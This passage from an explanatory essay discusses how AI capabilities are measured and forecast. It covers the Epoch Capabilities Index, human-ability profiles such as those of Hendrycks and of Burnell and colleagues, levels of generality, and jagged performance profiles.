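These examples would matter less if systems that did well on one task nearly always did well on the others. Psychologists find such a pattern in people and describe it with a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on mental tests. If AI systems have a strong general factor, most reasonable ways of weighting the tasks will produce similar rankings.

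The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single capability number. To check how well this number summarizes a model's performance, Ho and colleagues compared the benchmark scores predicted from it with the model's actual scores. On average, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. These figures may be somewhat optimistic for new benchmarks, because Ho and colleagues had fitted the capability numbers to many of the same scores.

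A single combined score can also predict results better than a specialised test. When Ho and colleagues predicted METR's time horizons, their combined capability score had an R² of 0.85. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than predicting the average horizon for every model, even though it tests software engineering, as many of METR's tasks do. Six other benchmarks had a higher R² than the combined score, but each had results for at most 13 of the models in METR's data, so their advantage may have been luck.

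The *AGI Safety Literature Review* predicts that if two agents with significantly different Legg-Hutter scores have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the one with the higher score will usually succeed. This is plausible for a long conflict that draws on many abilities, but less so for a narrow one. For example, Deep Blue would beat Legg and Hutter's simple learning agent at chess, even though Deep Blue probably has the lower score.

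AI systems' scores on different tests can be strongly correlated even if the systems have no single underlying ability. Suppose two tests measure entirely separate skills, and developers improve both with each generation of models. The average score on each test is 20% in the first generation, 50% in the second and 80% in the third. Within each generation, every model scores five points above or below the average on each test, and the two scores are uncorrelated. Across all three generations, the correlation between the tests is still 0.96.

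Shared training practices could produce this pattern. Developers have increased training compute and improved their data at around the same time, and many have worked on the same skills, such as mathematics and coding. Models from different generations would then differ on almost every test, whether or not the tests drew on a common ability. Ho and colleagues included models from several years, so some of the variation their number explains is the difference between old and new models. Comparing models with similar release dates and training compute would be a better way to check for a common ability.

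The errors in Ho and colleagues' predictions also suggest that training practice matters. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers consider this weak evidence that Anthropic has focused more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks that combine text with images.

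A forecaster doesn't need to know why the scores are correlated as long as developers keep training their models in similar ways. If developers began to specialise, past correlations would become less reliable. The total is less useful for choosing between two leading models than for comparing models released years apart. Suppose scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models. If the total accounts for 81% of the variation, predictions based on it will typically be off by about nine points. The gaps between Astra and Fable were about that large, so those predictions could easily miss them.

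### Profiles based on human abilities

GPT-5's profile is more informative than its total of 57%. It scored zero on long-term memory storage, which suggests it will struggle in a job where it has to remember corrections and preferences from one week to the next. The rest of its profile suggests it will do much better at writing a self-contained document.

A high total score doesn't show that a system has reached human level. A system could score 90% with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory storage, or with 9 of the 10 available points on every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires a system to match humans across the whole profile of abilities, so the first system would clearly fail. It also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it, which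 makes the score hard to relate to autonomous work.

The test by Hendrycks and colleagues measures what well-educated people can commonly do, and excludes specialised economic know-how and physical skills. They don't present it as a direct predictor of automation. The test also has a low ceiling. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model could not raise that part of the score even by settling open problems, as Astra did with two Erdős conjectures.

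*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different profile, which compares AI systems directly with a sample of people. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech, text and movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

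For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks, instructions and tools to the AI and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The AI's score would be the percentage of these people it outperformed. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical systems. They say that attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition still lack adequate benchmarks.

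A percentile makes it easier to predict where a system could replace or assist people. If a system is at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 10th for learning, an employer might expect it to do well in a job with fixed procedures but badly in one whose procedures keep changing. Burnell and colleagues warn that such a profile can't replace testing the system on the actual work. They also recommend measuring response speed for every faculty, since a system that fixes a bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

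Percentiles for separate faculties can mislead readers who combine them. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. It outperforms at least half the people on each faculty, but they may be different people for each faculty. If the faculties were unrelated in humans, a system exactly at the median on all ten would match or beat only about one person in 1,000 on every faculty. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but it would reach half only if the same people were below the median on every faculty.

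Percentiles also stop rising once a system outperforms everyone in the sample. The profile can then still show where the system is weak, but it can't measure further progress in its strongest faculties.

### Levels of performance and generality

A coarser approach is to sort systems into levels. Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind proposed such a scheme in 2023 after analysing nine definitions and case studies of AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they rate a system's performance separately from its breadth, which is either narrow or general. At the first performance level, "Emerging", a system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. Genewein and colleagues take human-level AI to mean a higher level, "Competent AGI", which is roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

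Rating breadth separately distinguishes AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level, from a system that is moderately good at many things. A forecaster could expect the second system to cope better with unfamiliar office work, even if both had the same total score. General systems in this scheme must also be able to do metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills. Physical abilities make a system more general but are not required.

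*Defining AI Agents* also describes an objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) to treating generality as a choice between narrow and general. They propose five levels based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. An agent at the fourth level can operate successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains. Having more levels makes it easier to see agents gradually become more general, but someone still has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins. An agent at the fourth level also might not be able to work in the domain a particular employer needs.

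Genewein and colleagues cite later work by Morris and others (2026) on jagged profiles, in which a system is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. They expect the first AI to reach median human level on most cognitive tasks to already be superhuman on many of them. Calling this system "human-level" would therefore describe its weaker areas and could greatly understate its abilities elsewhere.

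### Predicting results on particular tasks

To predict whether a system will succeed at a new task, a forecaster needs to know what the task requires as well as what the system can do. Suppose system X has a reasoning ability of 8 and a memory of 2, while system Y has 5 for both, so their totals are equal. Only Y can do a task that needs at least 4 of each, and only X can do one that needs 7 for reasoning and 1 for memory. Burnell and colleagues suggest estimating a system's abilities with item response theory, a family of statistical methods closely related to the ECI's formula. Applying these methods to each ability separately could put tasks and systems on the same scale for that ability.

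How closely a system's results follow task difficulty also matters. Suppose two systems each complete 50 of 100 tasks, but the first completes the 50 easiest and the second completes half the tasks at every level of difficulty. We can predict whether the first system will complete a new task from the task's difficulty alone, but difficulty doesn't help us predict the second system's result. GPT-5 resembled the second system on METR's tasks near its time horizon.

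*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* argues that a system can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if its reliability varies in ways users can't predict. Suppose a model correctly processes 900 of 1,000 documents. If all 100 failures are handwritten documents, a company can give the handwritten documents to a person and automate the rest. If the failures are scattered among documents that look alike, someone may have to check all 1,000. The success rate is 90% in both cases, but only the first saves much labour.

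Uneven abilities also make it hard to judge how close a system is to a distant goal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system better than people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. It recommends tracking several abilities instead of a single threshold.

Forecasts based on the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues can differ greatly depending on whether they use the total or the separate ability scores. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. But long-term memory storage stayed at zero, and if that trend continued, AI would never reach 100%. Two models are too few to make either forecast reliable, and a missing ability can appear quickly, as on-the-spot reasoning did when it went from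 0% to 7% of a possible 10%. The separate scores at least show which ability would have to improve. A forecaster could, for example, follow research on continual learning and revise the date if a model began to retain what it had learned.
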